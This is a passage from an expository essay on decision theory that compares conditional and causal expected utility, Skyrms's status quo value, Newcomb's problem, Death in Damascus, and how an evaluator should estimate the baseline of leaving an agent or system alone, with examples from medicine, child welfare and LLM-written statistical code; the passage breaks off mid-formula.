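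Liu and Price draw a deeper explanation from the philosopher Richard Moran. If you ask people whether they believe it is raining, they think about the weather, not their own minds. Similarly, if you ask a diner which wine they are going to order, they think about the wines. Liu and Price imagine the owner of a bed and breakfast asking a guest, "Will you have toast today?" and "Do you expect to order toast tomorrow?" A guest who says yes to the first question has placed an order, which the owner can charge for, while a guest who says yes to the second has only made a forecast. But if the owner asks both whether the guest will have toast today and whether they expect to order it today, the second question repeats the first.

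In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019), Liu and Price argue that much of the dispute is about words. In Frank Ramsey's 1926 theory, having a degree of belief means being disposed to choose some gambles over others. A gamble on whether an agent will accept another gamble just adds a prize for accepting it, so the theory has no place for probabilities of present acts. But the theory is easy to extend. If an agent carries a phone whose assistant forecasts the agent's choices from past purchases and restaurant bookings, the agent and phone together have probabilities for what the agent is about to do.

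James Joyce defended act probabilities against Levi in 2002, but Liu and Price argue that the two largely agree. In Joyce's account, becoming more confident that you will decide on an act is part of coming to decide on it, and this confidence tends to be self-fulfilling. Joyce agrees that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning. He also holds that free agents may ignore evidence about what they are likely to do. Vavova's *Deliberation and prediction* describes a stronger view, on which rational agents must ignore such evidence while deliberating.

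The baseline is a forecast based on evidence, so agreement about words would not give the agent one. Confidence that grows as the agent makes up their mind comes partly from the decision itself, so an agent who wants to know what was likely to happen anyway should use a forecast from before they began deliberating, or the phone's forecast.

### Who makes the forecast, and when

The objection to act probabilities applies only to an agent who is still deciding, not to an outside evaluator. The hospital administrator can bet that the physician will treat the next patient, and the bet gives the administrator no power to make it happen. Levi agrees that if someone has no control over an act, a bet on it can measure their belief, and their preferences about the act are irrelevant.

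The administrator is also deciding whether to intervene, and so has no probability for intervening if the strong thesis is true. But the baseline only requires the probabilities of the physician's acts given that the administrator stays out, and the strong thesis allows conditional probabilities. A problem may arise if the evaluator and the agent face the same decision. In another of Hájek's examples, someone believes that their twin will choose whatever they choose. Under the strong thesis, they can't forecast the twin's choice while making their own.

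Agents can usually forecast their own later acts as well. Levi accepts that people can view their future choices as they view other people's. A bet that you will exercise next month might motivate you to exercise, which would make it a poor measure of belief. To avoid this, Rabinowicz imagines a bet that you forget as soon as you place it. This doesn't work for a choice you are making now, because you have no time to forget the bet before you choose. Under the strong thesis, you also can't give a single probability for a later act that depends on your present choice. If you are deciding whether to join a gym, you can say how likely you are to exercise next month if you join and if you don't, but you can't combine the two figures.

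A choice can therefore have both a third-person baseline, which uses an outsider's probabilities, and a first-person baseline, which uses the agent's own. The teacher who gave the pupil a 0.2 chance of revising had a baseline of 6. If the pupil thinks on Monday that there is a 0.6 chance of revising at the weekend, the pupil's own baseline is 8, with the same utilities of 10 and 5. A supervised study session worth 7 would be better than the teacher's baseline but worse than the pupil's. We should trust whichever forecast rests on better evidence. The pupil may know about a private resolution, but the teacher may better remember whether the pupil kept earlier ones. If the strong thesis is right, the pupil has no first-person baseline when deciding at the weekend, but the teacher's baseline remains.

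Hájek describes someone who forecasts an agent's choice from detailed evidence and then discovers that they are the agent. He finds it odd that the forecaster's probabilities for that choice should suddenly vanish. Liu and Price accept that these probabilities vanish while the forecaster is deliberating. But the evidence is still as good as it was before, and a colleague with the same evidence could keep using the same baseline.

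A different problem does affect outsiders. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers an agent whose decision procedure takes a prediction of its behaviour as an input and then selects a different behaviour. No prediction given to this agent can be correct, even if the predictor has full information about the agent and its situation. An evaluator can avoid the problem by keeping the prediction from the agent.

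### Influence diagrams

Some formal models leave out act probabilities. An influence diagram represents a decision problem as a graph, with nodes for decisions, utilities and the other variables. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) give every node except the decision an equation, as in a causal model. E[u] is undefined until the agent selects a policy, which supplies the missing equation and gives every variable a probability distribution.

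The physician's diagram would contain the patient's type, the type the patient seems to have, the treatment and the recovery. The physician's usual policy gives 0.74, and treating only the patients who seem to be type B would give 0.26. Every other policy gives a value between these two. An administrator who has watched the physician at work knows which policy to add to the empty treatment node. The empty node doesn't support the strong thesis. Analysts leave it empty to find the best policy, not because the physician is unpredictable.

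Without records, an analyst might assume that the agent will follow an optimal policy, one that maximises the agent's expected utility. But several policies may tie for the agent and still differ in value to the evaluator. Suppose two drugs work equally well, and the physician cares only about recovery. The administrator also counts a cost of 0.1 for each patient who receives the more expensive drug. The physician treats half the patients, so the administrator's baseline is 0.74 if the physician always uses the cheaper drug and 0.69 if they always use the other. The administrator can't work out which baseline is correct just from knowing that the physician's policy is optimal.

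### Several equilibria

A similar problem arises when agents respond to each other. Suppose two friends want to meet but can't communicate, and each must go to either the park or the café. The table shows one friend's payoff, and the game is the same for the other.

| | Other friend goes to the park | Other friend goes to the café |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the park | 2 | 0 |
| Go to the café | 0 | 1 |

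In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own behaviour. In one equilibrium of this game, both friends go to the park and get 2 each. In another, both go to the café and get 1 each. In a third, they choose at random. If one friend goes to the park with probability p, the other can expect 2p from the park and 1 − p from the café. These are equal when p = 1/3, which gives each friend an expected payoff of 2/3. The baseline for each friend could therefore be 2, 1 or 2/3, depending on the equilibrium.

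Suppose an organiser could send both friends to a museum, where each would get 1.5. Each would lose 0.5 if they were both going to the park, gain 0.5 if they were both going to the café, and gain about 0.83 if they were choosing at random. The organiser can't tell whether to intervene just from knowing that the friends are rational.

Stronger assumptions about what the friends know still don't determine where they will go. Skyrms discusses a result by Robert Aumann about players who start with the same probabilities and have common knowledge that they will all maximise expected utility. Such players must be in a correlated equilibrium, in which they may act on private information that is related to what the others know. If they also already know what they are going to do, they are in a Nash equilibrium. The friends can meet all these conditions by both going to the park or by both going to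 the café.

The organiser needs a probability for each combination of acts, and knowing how often each friend goes to the park isn't enough. Suppose each goes to the park half the time. If they both go to the park on sunny days and to the café on cloudy days, they always meet, and each has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, so the museum would make no difference. If each friend decides by tossing a separate coin, they meet only half the time and each has an expected payoff of 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.75, which the museum would double.

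Aumann's result assumes that the players have probabilities for their own acts, and Levi rejects it for that reason. The organiser is an outsider and doesn't need to settle their disagreement. If past meetings suggest that the friends will both go to the park with probability 0.7 and both go to the café with probability 0.3, the baseline is 1.7 for each friend. Sending them to the museum would then make each friend worse off by 0.2.

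## Why can the average over acts differ from the value of leaving the agent alone?

Two friends who each go to the park half the time can expect 1.5 each if they both follow the weather, but only 0.75 each if they toss separate coins. The philosopher Brian Skyrms built a theory of deliberation around an average that comes to 0.75 in both cases, because it leaves out any connection between an agent's acts and the state of the world. He called this average the value of the status quo, which makes it sound like the value of leaving the agent alone. The two values are often equal, but when they differ, an evaluator who uses the wrong one can mistake a helpful intervention for a harmful one.

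### The status quo value

In Skyrms's model, an undecided agent is in a "state of indecision", which is a list of act probabilities. (Skyrms assumes that agents have such probabilities, despite the objections in the previous section.) The status quo value is the average of the acts' causal expected utilities, weighted by those probabilities:

SQ = Σₐ P(a) E[u | do(a)]

The baseline is the same average with E[u | a] in place of E[u | do(a)]. In *Dynamic Deliberation*, Harper (1993) describes the status quo value as the expected utility of a "mixed act", in which chance selects each act with the agent's current probability for it. *Deliberation Dynamics* (2008), an online simulator of the model, uses the name "virtual utility" for this value.

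Skyrms's agents compare each act with this average and lean towards the acts worth more. A rule for revising act probabilities "seeks the good" if it raises the probability only of acts worth more than the status quo, and raises the combined probability of all such acts.

An agent may have reason to move gradually towards the act that seems best instead of doing it at once, because starting to favour an act may teach the agent something, such as what a good predictor will have foreseen. Pacuit (2012), in *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, explains that agents should keep deliberating if they think such information might change their decision, provided that deliberating has no drawbacks.

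One rule that seeks the good starts from an act's covetability, which is the amount by which it beats the status quo, or zero if it doesn't:

cov(a) = max(E[u | do(a)] − SQ, 0)

The Nash rule then gives each act a new probability:

P′(a) = [k P(a) + cov(a)] / [k + Σ_b cov(b)]

The denominator sums over all the acts so that the probabilities add up to 1. The number k is an "index of caution", and a larger k makes the agent move more slowly.

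To see the rule at work, change the friends' game so that Ann prefers the park and Bob prefers the café. Meeting in the park gives Ann 2 and Bob 1, meeting in the café gives Ann 1 and Bob 2, and missing each other gives both of them 0. In Pacuit's numbers, Ann starts with a 0.2 probability of going to the park and Bob with 0.4. One step for Ann goes as follows:

1. The park is worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 to her, and the café is worth 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.
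2. Her status quo value is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.64.
3. The covetability of the park is 0.8 − 0.64 = 0.16, and that of the café is 0.
4. With k = 10, her new probability of going to the park is (10 × 0.2 + 0.16) / (10 + 0.16), or about 0.213. With k = 1 it would be about 0.31.

Bob does the same and lowers his own probability of going to the park to about 0.379. Each friend then works through the other's calculation, updates and repeats. After four steps, Bob's probability has fallen below 1/3, which makes the café better for Ann. She switches to the café, and they both end up heading there. If Ann had done what looked best at the start, she would have gone to the park.

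The rule is named after the mathematician John Nash, who used it with k = 1 in *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951) to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium. The rule is a continuous map from the set of strategy combinations to itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one combination unchanged. In any such combination, no act has any covetability, so nobody can gain by switching. Biologists use the same kind of average in the replicator equation, where a strategy spreads if its fitness is above the population's average and declines if it is below.

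Ann's antecedent expected utility is also 0.64. She and Bob choose independently, so they meet in the park with probability 0.08 and in the café with probability 0.48, and 0.08 × 2 + 0.48 × 1 = 0.64.

### The gap between the two averages

Let s range over states of the world that the agent's acts do not cause, such as a patient's type, and let u(a, s) be the expected utility of doing a in state s. Someone who brings about a leaves the probabilities of the states as they were, so

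E[u | do(a)] = Σₛ P(s) u(a, s)

Skyrms points out that the conditional expected utility has the same form, with P(s | a) in place of P(s). Now average both over the acts. Since P(a)P(s | a) = P(a, s), the probability of the act and the state together, we get

E[u] = Σₐ Σₛ P(a, s) u(a, s)

SQ = Σₐ Σₛ P(a) P(s) u(a, s)

and the gap is

E[u] − SQ = Σₐ Σₛ [P(a, s) − P(a)P(s)] u(a, s)

If acts and states are independent, P(a, s) equals P(a)P(s) and every term is zero. The gap is also zero if utility is the sum of a part that depends only on the act and a part that depends only on the state, u(a, s) = f(a) + g(s). The average of f depends only on how often the agent performs each act, and the average of g depends only on how often each state occurs, so neither is affected by which acts go with which states.

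With two acts and two states, the gap is the product of two numbers, c × d:

c = P(a₁, s₁) − P(a₁)P(s₁)

d = [u(a₁, s₁) − u(a₂, s₁)] − [u(a₁, s₂) − u(a₂, s₂)]

The first number measures how much more often act 1 and state 1 occur together than they would by chance. The second measures how much larger act 1's advantage over act 2 is in state 1 than in state 2. The gap is positive if the agent tends to perform each act in the state where that act does relatively well, and negative if the agent tends to perform each act where it does relatively badly.

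The physician treats half of all patients, and half of all patients are type A. Treatment and type A would coincide in 25% of patients by chance, but they coincide in 45%, so c = 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.2. Treatment raises the chance of recovery by 0.6 for type A and lowers it by 0.6 for type B, so d = 0.6 − (−0.6) = 1.2. The gap is 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24. Treating everyone and treating no one are each worth 0.5, so the status quo value is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. The antecedent expected utility is 0.74, which is 0.24 higher.

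A clinic that replaced the physician's judgement with a coin toss would cure half its patients. In general, the status quo value is the value of a soft intervention that replaces the agent with a chance device, which performs each act as often as the agent does but independently of the state. For the physician, this replacement discards the diagnosis, which is why an overseer should care about the 0.24.

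The gap also depends on whose probabilities we use. When a patient seems to be type A, the physician gives type A a probability of 0.9 and is certain to treat. An act that is certain is independent of everything else, so both averages are 0.74 for the physician. They differ for the administrator, who doesn't have the physician's information.

A strong correlation doesn't guarantee a gap. Cheryl is far more likely to eat a banana on days when she has a potassium deficiency, but the pleasure of the banana and the pain of the migraine simply add up. Her status quo value is 0.26 × (−4.2) + 0.74 × (−5.2) = −4.94, the same as her antecedent expected utility.

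### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the best-known case of this kind in 1960. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, another chapter of Schwarz's lecture notes, contains a version in which you may take either a blue box alone or the blue box and a transparent box containing £1,000. Last night a demon scanned your brain and predicted your choice. If it predicted that you would take only the blue box, it put £1,000,000 inside. Otherwise it left the blue box empty. You think the prediction is 95% likely to be right.

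| | £1,000,000 in the blue box | Nothing in the blue box |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the blue box | £1,000,000 | £0 |
| Take both boxes | £1,001,000 | £1,000 |

Evidential decision theorists would take only the blue box. Its conditional expected utility is £950,000, against £51,000 for both boxes, and almost everyone who takes it alone leaves with a million. Causal decision theorists would take both, because the contents are already settled and the two boxes together always hold £1,000 more than the blue box alone. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes a friend who has looked inside the blue box and would advise you to take both, whatever they saw. People who take only the blue box do tend to end up richer, but people who fly business class are also richer than average, and buying a business-class ticket won't make you rich.

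To calculate the baseline, suppose you are equally likely to take one box or both. The million is then in the box with probability 0.5, so the causal expected utilities are £500,000 for taking one box and £501,000 for taking both.

| | Conditional | Causal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the blue box | £950,000 | £500,000 | +£450,000 |
| Both boxes | £51,000 | £501,000 | −£450,000 |
| Average | £500,500 | £500,500 | £0 |

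For each act the two figures are £450,000 apart, but the differences cancel because the payoff is the sum of a part that depends on the state and a part that depends on the act. You get the contents of the blue box whatever you do, and another £1,000 if you take the transparent one. The differences cancel exactly only if utility is proportional to money. If £1,000 adds less utility for a millionaire, the gap is slightly positive, because the people who take the extra £1,000 are mostly those who found the blue box empty.

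If an outsider forces you to take only the blue box after the demon has filled it, your expected utility falls by £500, from the baseline of £500,500 to £500,000. If the outsider instead only learns that you will take one box, they should raise their estimate of your winnings by £449,500.

Taking both boxes is always worth more than the status quo unless the agent is already sure to do it. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, notes that an agent who deliberates causally may therefore become confident that they will take both boxes and that the blue one is empty. As the probability of taking both rises from 0.5 to 1, the status quo value falls from £500,500 to £51,000, and the antecedent expected utility falls with it. The agent's prospects look worse at every step, even though each step is towards the act with the higher causal expected utility. A causal decision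 theorist would say that the deliberation has only given the agent bad news about what was already in the box, without removing any money from it.

### Death in Damascus

In a story that Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought into decision theory, a man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says that he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him and explains that he was surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. Suppose that Death predicts perfectly where the man will be, that the man knows this, and that survival is worth 1 and death 0.

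| | Death waits in Damascus | Death waits in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 1 |
| Go to Aleppo | 1 | 0 |

If the man is equally likely to be in either city, so is Death. Each act then has a causal expected utility of 0.5, and the status quo value is also 0.5. But the man always meets Death, so the antecedent expected utility is 0. The man stays in Damascus and Death is there half the time, instead of the quarter of the time we would expect if the two were independent, so c = 0.25. Staying is worse by 1 if Death is in Damascus and better by 1 if Death is in Aleppo, so d = −2 and the gap is −0.5.

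Deliberation can widen the gap between the two averages. If the man leans towards Aleppo with probability 0.6, he should give Death a 0.6 probability of waiting there. Aleppo is then worth 0.4, Damascus 0.6 and the status quo 0.48, so he shifts towards Damascus. Armendt explains that, under plausible assumptions, this process settles at equal probabilities. The status quo value is then 0.5, its maximum, but the man's chance of survival is still zero.

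The figure of 0.5 is right if Death can foresee the man's indecision but not how he will break the tie, because where the man goes is then independent of where Death waits. Schwarz argues in *Decision problems without equilibria* that Skyrms was wrong to use the weighted average in every case. If Death can foresee how the tie will break, being undecided is as fatal as choosing outright. An undecided man who knows this would prefer either city to his indecision, since each seems to offer an even chance, but he can't settle on either.

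The philosopher Dmitri Gallow replied to Schwarz that the problem comes from treating indecision as an extra option. If indecision is an option with its own low value, the theory seems both to require the man to be undecided between the two cities and to forbid it. Schwarz agrees that indecision isn't an extra option, but maintains that its value must include whatever is bad about being undecided. For an evaluator, Schwarz's point matters more, because the man's prospects depend on what Death can foresee, regardless of what we count as an option.

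*Death in Damascus*, an article on the website LessWrong, describes a case in which using the wrong average loses money. Eliezer Yudkowsky put the case to James Joyce, who defends a theory on which deliberation should reach equilibrium. Besides choosing a city, the man can buy a ticket for $1 that pays $11 if he survives. At equilibrium he thinks he has a 50% chance of surviving in either city, so the ticket seems to be worth $5.50. He buys it and is certain to lose the dollar.

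The error can also lead someone to refuse help. The philosopher Arif Ahmed imagined offering the man a coin whose fall Death can't predict, for a small fee. Letting the coin choose the city would give the man an even chance of survival. Compared with the antecedent expected utility of 0, that is worth almost any fee below 0.5. Compared with the status quo value of 0.5, it is worth nothing. *Dicing with death*, a post on Schwarz's blog, distinguishes four versions of the case:

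| What Death can foresee | Value of staying undecided | Value of tossing the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how indecision ends | 0.5 | 0.5 − fee |
| Only the coin | 0.5 | −fee |
| Only how indecision ends | 0 | 0.5 − fee |
| Both | 0 | −fee |

The status quo value is 0.5 in every row, so it is wrong in the last two. The coin is worth buying only in the third row, the version Ahmed had in mind. Schwarz thinks causal decision theory has no stable recommendation there. If the man is certain to toss the coin, he should expect an even chance of survival from going straight to Aleppo, which would save him the fee.

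### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) turns the structure of Death in Damascus into a way to make money. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy. Both think the prediction is 75% likely to be right.

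A buyer who follows causal decision theory reasons that the contents are settled. The seller can't have predicted that the buyer would buy both boxes, so at least one box contains $3. The buyer's probabilities that each box contains $3 must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one box has a probability of 0.5 or more. Buying that box has a causal expected value of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so the buyer buys a box.

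A box that the buyer has chosen is full only if the seller's prediction was wrong, so an onlooker who knows that the buyer will buy one should expect 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. If the buyer is equally likely to buy either box, and the seller has certainly predicted one of them, the status quo value is $0.50 and the gap is −$0.75. Once the buyer has paid the dollar, the buyer agrees with the onlooker.

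In a second version, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday, offers on Monday to cancel the sale for $0.20, and otherwise offers the boxes on Tuesday. The buyer can't commit on Monday to refusing the boxes, and knows that they will buy one. On Monday the buyer forecasts the result of that purchase as an onlooker would, and expects to lose $0.25 on average. Paying $0.20 is better than that, so the buyer pays and is certain to lose money. A buyer who refused both offers would have lost nothing.

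The buyer uses both averages. On Monday they compare the fee with the antecedent expected utility of leaving their later self alone, and on Tuesday they would compare the boxes using causal expected utilities. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that an evidential decision theorist who expected to follow causal decision theory on Tuesday would also pay the fee, so the Monday decision isn't the source of the problem.

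### How causal decision theorists can reply

The seller can profit even if she predicts the buyer's choice only slightly better than by guessing. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. A box with an even chance of being full then seems worth $1.05, while the box that the buyer picks is worth only 0.45 × $2.10, or about $0.95. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors against people and has won 61% more often than it has lost. If the buyer is a computer program whose code the seller has read, she could predict a deterministic choice perfectly.

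Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, objects that the argument relies on the buyer's beliefs from before deliberation. Schwarz prefers a version of causal decision theory on which an act must have the highest expected utility at the moment of choice. A buyer about to take the first box should think it is probably empty and the second is probably full. A buyer about to take the second should think the reverse, and one about to walk away should think both are probably full. None of these choices is stable, so the buyer should remain undecided between the boxes.

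This reply succeeds if the seller can't foresee how the indecision will end, because the purchase is then independent of the prediction and the gap disappears. The buyer pays $1 for an even chance of $3 and can expect to gain $0.50, which is more than an evidential decision theorist would get by refusing, so there is no reason to pay the $0.20.

If the seller can foresee how the indecision will end, no choice or state of indecision is stable. Schwarz says refusing both boxes is still intuitively better than buying one, and sees no appeal in the idea that buying is right. That seems correct, but it is hard to explain in causal terms. The obvious reason to refuse is that people who buy a box lose $0.25 on average, but causal decision theorists disregard this kind of conditional expected utility in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz also considers the possibility that rationality neither permits nor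 forbids any option here. In that case, someone who knows they will buy a box anyway would be right to pay the $0.20.

Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that causal decision theory in its usual form never strictly prefers tossing a coin to buying the better-looking box, so some buyers who follow it will never toss one. The seller can also discourage coin tosses by watching the buyer and emptying both boxes if she sees a coin. Tossing it then causes a loss, so a causal decision theorist will pick a box without it.

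Armendt doesn't think deliberation has to reach equilibrium. On this view, causal decision theory evaluates the acts correctly at each moment, given the agent's beliefs at the time, and the agent should act on whichever evaluation is current when deliberation ends. An agent who does reach equilibrium, or can see where deliberation is heading, should "just pick" one of the tied acts. This is sensible advice when thinking takes a lot of time or effort. But a buyer who just picks a box still loses $0.25 on average if the seller can foresee the pick.

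Other replies concern the $0.20. Causal decision theorists would pay to commit to taking one box in Newcomb's problem before the demon scans their brain, although they would take both afterwards. Most decision theorists find nothing wrong with this, because the commitment affects what the demon puts in the box and the later choice doesn't. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that defence, but argue that it doesn't apply to their case, because the seller has already made her prediction by Monday and nothing happens between Monday and Tuesday to justify a change of view.

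A causal decision theorist could instead choose a whole policy on Monday and follow it on Tuesday. Whatever the seller has predicted, refusing both offers is better than paying the $0.20, so this buyer keeps it. Planning ahead this way doesn't help a buyer who faces only the Tuesday offer and has no earlier policy to follow.

A more promising change is to let the buyer hold several sets of probabilities and judge each act by the worst of them. On one set the first box is probably empty, and on another the second is. Each purchase then looks like a loss, so the buyer refuses both. The buyer would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that is better by £1,000 on every set. But someone who judges acts by their worst case will also turn down some good bets when nobody is trying to predict their choices.

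Closing the gap would not stop causal decision theorists from losing money. Schwarz discusses a case from Gallow in which you take one of three boxes arranged in a circle and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next. A reliable predictor has put nothing in the box it expects you to end up with, $100 in the one after it, and a debt of $100 in the one before it. If you swap, your first box probably contains the debt and the next box nothing. If you keep your first box, it probably contains nothing and the next box $100. Either way, the next box seems to be worth $100 more, so a causal decision theorist pays to swap and loses $60. An evidential decision theorist keeps the first box and breaks even.

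If the predictor expected you to end up with either your own box or the next one, swapping adds $40 in both states, so the gap is zero. Schwarz therefore compares the case to Newcomb's problem. The predictor puts a debt in the boxes that causal decision theorists will pick up first and nothing in those that evidential decision theorists will pick up, so the two groups start from different positions.

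## Is leaving a system alone the same as doing nothing?

When an evaluator leaves a system alone, the agents inside it keep acting, so the result can be very different from what would happen if those agents did nothing. Suppose a passenger in a car on a winding road is thinking of grabbing the wheel. If the passenger keeps still, the driver will steer round the next bend, whereas the car would leave the road if the driver did nothing. Grabbing the wheel is better than the driver doing nothing, but probably worse than letting the driver drive.

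The passenger could also forecast the whole journey, including the chance that they will grab the wheel. An evaluator can therefore confuse the baseline with an expected utility that includes the evaluator's own chance of intervening, or with the expected utility if the system itself does nothing.

### The evaluator's own chance of intervening

Suppose intervening has an expected utility of 10 and staying out has an expected utility of 4. An evaluator who thinks they will intervene with probability 0.6 forecasts an overall expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6. The real gain from intervening is 6, the difference between intervening and staying out. Intervening is only 2.4 better than the forecast, because the forecast already includes most of that gain. If the chance of intervening is p, the gain over the forecast is (1 − p) times the real gain, so an evaluator who was certain to intervene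 would measure no gain.

The forecast correctly shows which of two options is better, but with three options it can make a helpful intervention look harmful. For example, a cheaper intervention worth 6 is 2 better than staying out, but 1.6 worse than the forecast of 7.6.

In Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of a tautology is an average over everything that might happen, including what the evaluator might do. If the evaluator could make a difference, this average is guaranteed to equal the baseline only when they are certain not to intervene. If they might intervene, they should calculate the baseline on the supposition that they don't.

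The evaluator also has to say how long they would leave the system alone. Suppose intervening today is worth 10, waiting and intervening tomorrow is worth 9, and never intervening is worth 4. Intervening today is worth 6 more than never intervening, but only 1 more than waiting. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) estimates the effects of intervening on AI agents partway through a task. It includes a measure that assumes no further interventions follow. The paper also compares the value of intervening at selected points with the value of never intervening.

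### Records of past interventions

Evaluators often estimate a baseline from past records, which may include the results of earlier interventions. *Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of QRISK3, a tool that estimates a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. Its developers used data on people who were not taking statins, which reduce that risk, but ignored whether those people started taking them later. The tool therefore estimates risk under usual prescribing habits, not risk without statins.

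Suppose a group of patients has a 20% risk without statins and a 12% risk with them, and three-quarters of the group start taking them. The recorded risk is 0.75 × 12% + 0.25 × 20% = 14%. A doctor who prescribes statins only when the untreated risk is above 15% might see the 14% and prescribe nothing, leaving these patients with a 20% risk. Van Geloven and colleagues point out that decisions based on such a prediction can also make the prediction wrong, because the recorded risk depends on how many people receive treatment.

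The baseline depends on who is evaluating the intervention. For the doctor deciding whether to prescribe statins, leaving the system alone means not prescribing them, so the baseline is 20%. For a health minister considering an exercise campaign, the doctors are part of the system and will keep prescribing statins, so the baseline is 14%.

Zhang and Coston (2026) found in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target* that AI models that write statistical code often confuse the two figures. One of their tasks concerned a child-welfare office that decides which reports about families to investigate. The office needs to know how likely a child is to be referred again without an investigation. But its records include families it did investigate, some of whom did better because they received help. A model trained on all the records could rate similar families as low-risk and advise the office to leave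 them alone.

Zhang and Coston gave this task and two others, in healthcare and employment, to 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Without a hint, none of the six models they tested in August 2026 wrote suitable code for the child-welfare or healthcare task. The five newer models did so in 23% of child-welfare responses, 2% of healthcare responses and 78% of employment responses. In 57% of the newer models' child-welfare responses, the explanation acknowledged that past decisions had affected the outcomes, but the code did not properly correct for this. When the prompt specified what to estimate, how to estimate it and what to assume, 99–100% of responses had suitable code.

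One method is to train the model only on families the office did not investigate. This works if, among families with the same recorded features, the office's decision was unrelated to how the family would have fared without an investigation. If staff investigated some families because of something alarming in a caller's voice that nobody wrote down, the remaining families are safer on average than investigated families with the same records, and the model will underestimate the risk of leaving a family alone.

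Even when the records contain everything relevant, a simple average over the uninvestigated families can mislead. Suppose the office receives 500 reports about high-risk families and 500 about low-risk families. Without an investigation, 40% of the first group and 10% of the second would return. The office leaves alone 125 of the high-risk families and 375 of the low-risk ones. Their average risk is 17.5%, but this is conditional on learning that the office stayed out. If the office were made to stay out of every case, the average would be 25%, and it needs this figure to judge the value of its investigations. An analyst can recover it by weighting each uninvestigated family by one over its chance of being left alone, so that each high-risk family counts as 4 and each low-risk family as 4/3.

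### When the agents do nothing

In our earlier example, 74% of the physician's patients recover, but only 50% would if nobody received treatment. Suppose the administrator is considering a checklist that would replace the physician's judgement and identify the type correctly 70% of the time. The chance of recovery would be 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. This is 0.12 higher than if nobody were treated, but 0.12 lower than if the physician were left alone, so the administrator should not impose the checklist.

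Statisticians make the same distinction between an "observed regime" and a "never-treat" regime. An agent's natural choice is what the agent would do if nobody intervened on that choice. In *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes*, the observed regime gives each patient, at every stage, the treatment they would have received without an intervention. The authors note that they deliberately chose a different baseline from studies that use the never-treat regime. (They also look for regimes that improve on the observed one, which a later section discusses.)

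A trial of aspirin shows how large the difference can be. Rudolph, Cartus and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of the Natural Course in Causal Analysis*, studied women at high risk of losing a pregnancy, about half of whom were asked to take low-dose aspirin every day. The women in the aspirin group followed the instructions in about three-quarters of the weeks studied, and 70.4% became pregnant within 26 weeks. The researchers estimated that 75.4% would have become pregnant if they had always followed the instructions, which is 5.0 more pregnancies per 100 women than actually occurred, but 25.9 more than if they had never followed them.

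A clinic thinking of sending reminders should use the figure of 5.0, because most of the women were already taking the aspirin most of the time. The larger figure is more relevant to how much good the aspirin does. Similarly, the difference of 0.24 between the physician's results and treating nobody measures how much the physician's treatments contribute, which would matter to an administrator thinking of stopping them.

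The observed regime takes more work to model than the never-treat regime, because the analyst has to model what people choose to do. Rudolph and colleagues simulated 5,000 women week by week, predicting whether each one would take her pills as well as whether she would become pregnant. But they could check the simulated pregnancy rate in the aspirin group, 69.8%, against the actual rate of 70.4%. They couldn't do this for the case in which nobody took the pills, since that never happened. They warn that a good match doesn't guarantee that the rest of the model is correct.

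### The null act

Doing nothing has an exact meaning in the work of the philosopher John Pollock. Pollock (2002), in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, defines the null act, or "nil", as performing none of the listed alternatives. The marginal expected value of an act is its expected value minus that of the null act:

MEV(A) = EV(A) − EV(nil)

Subtracting the same number from every act's value doesn't change how the acts rank, but Pollock shows that it can matter when people are unsure whether they will be able to act. People sometimes can't do what they choose, or even try to. For example, you can't try to paint a wooden block red if you believe it has burned to ash. An obvious way to allow for this is to multiply the value of trying each act by the chance of being able to try it.

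Pollock tests this idea with a case in which you receive $10 whatever you do. Act A would bring you another $10, but you have only a 50% chance of being able to try it. Act B would bring you another $1, and you can certainly try it. Either act will succeed if you try it.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being able to try | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total if you try | $20 | $11 |
| Total × chance | $10 | $11 |
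| Extra over the null act | $10 | $1 |
| Extra × chance | $5 | $1 |

A is the better choice. If you choose A and can't try it, you still have $10, so choosing A is worth 0.5 × $20 + 0.5 × $10 = $15, against $11 for B. Discounting the totals puts B first because it counts being unable to try as having $0. Discounting the extra amounts avoids this mistake.

Comparing an act with the null act can also mislead when being able to try the act is itself good news. Suppose you have no money and a one-in-a-million chance of winning a $20 bill in a lottery. You can try to turn a $20 bill around in your hand only if you have won, so the expected value of trying is $20, while the null act is worth almost nothing. Turning the bill therefore seems to add nearly $20, although it adds nothing. The solution is to evaluate both trying and the null act on the assumption that you can try. You would then have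 $20 either way, so the difference is zero.

These corrections lead to Pollock's formula. If p is the chance of being able to try A, the expected utility of A is

p × [EV(try-A) − EV(nil/can-try-A)]

Pollock proves that this equals the amount by which the policy "try A if you can, and otherwise do nothing" improves on the null act. The policy is worth

p × EV(try-A) + (1 − p) × EV(nil/can't-try-A)

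and the null act is worth

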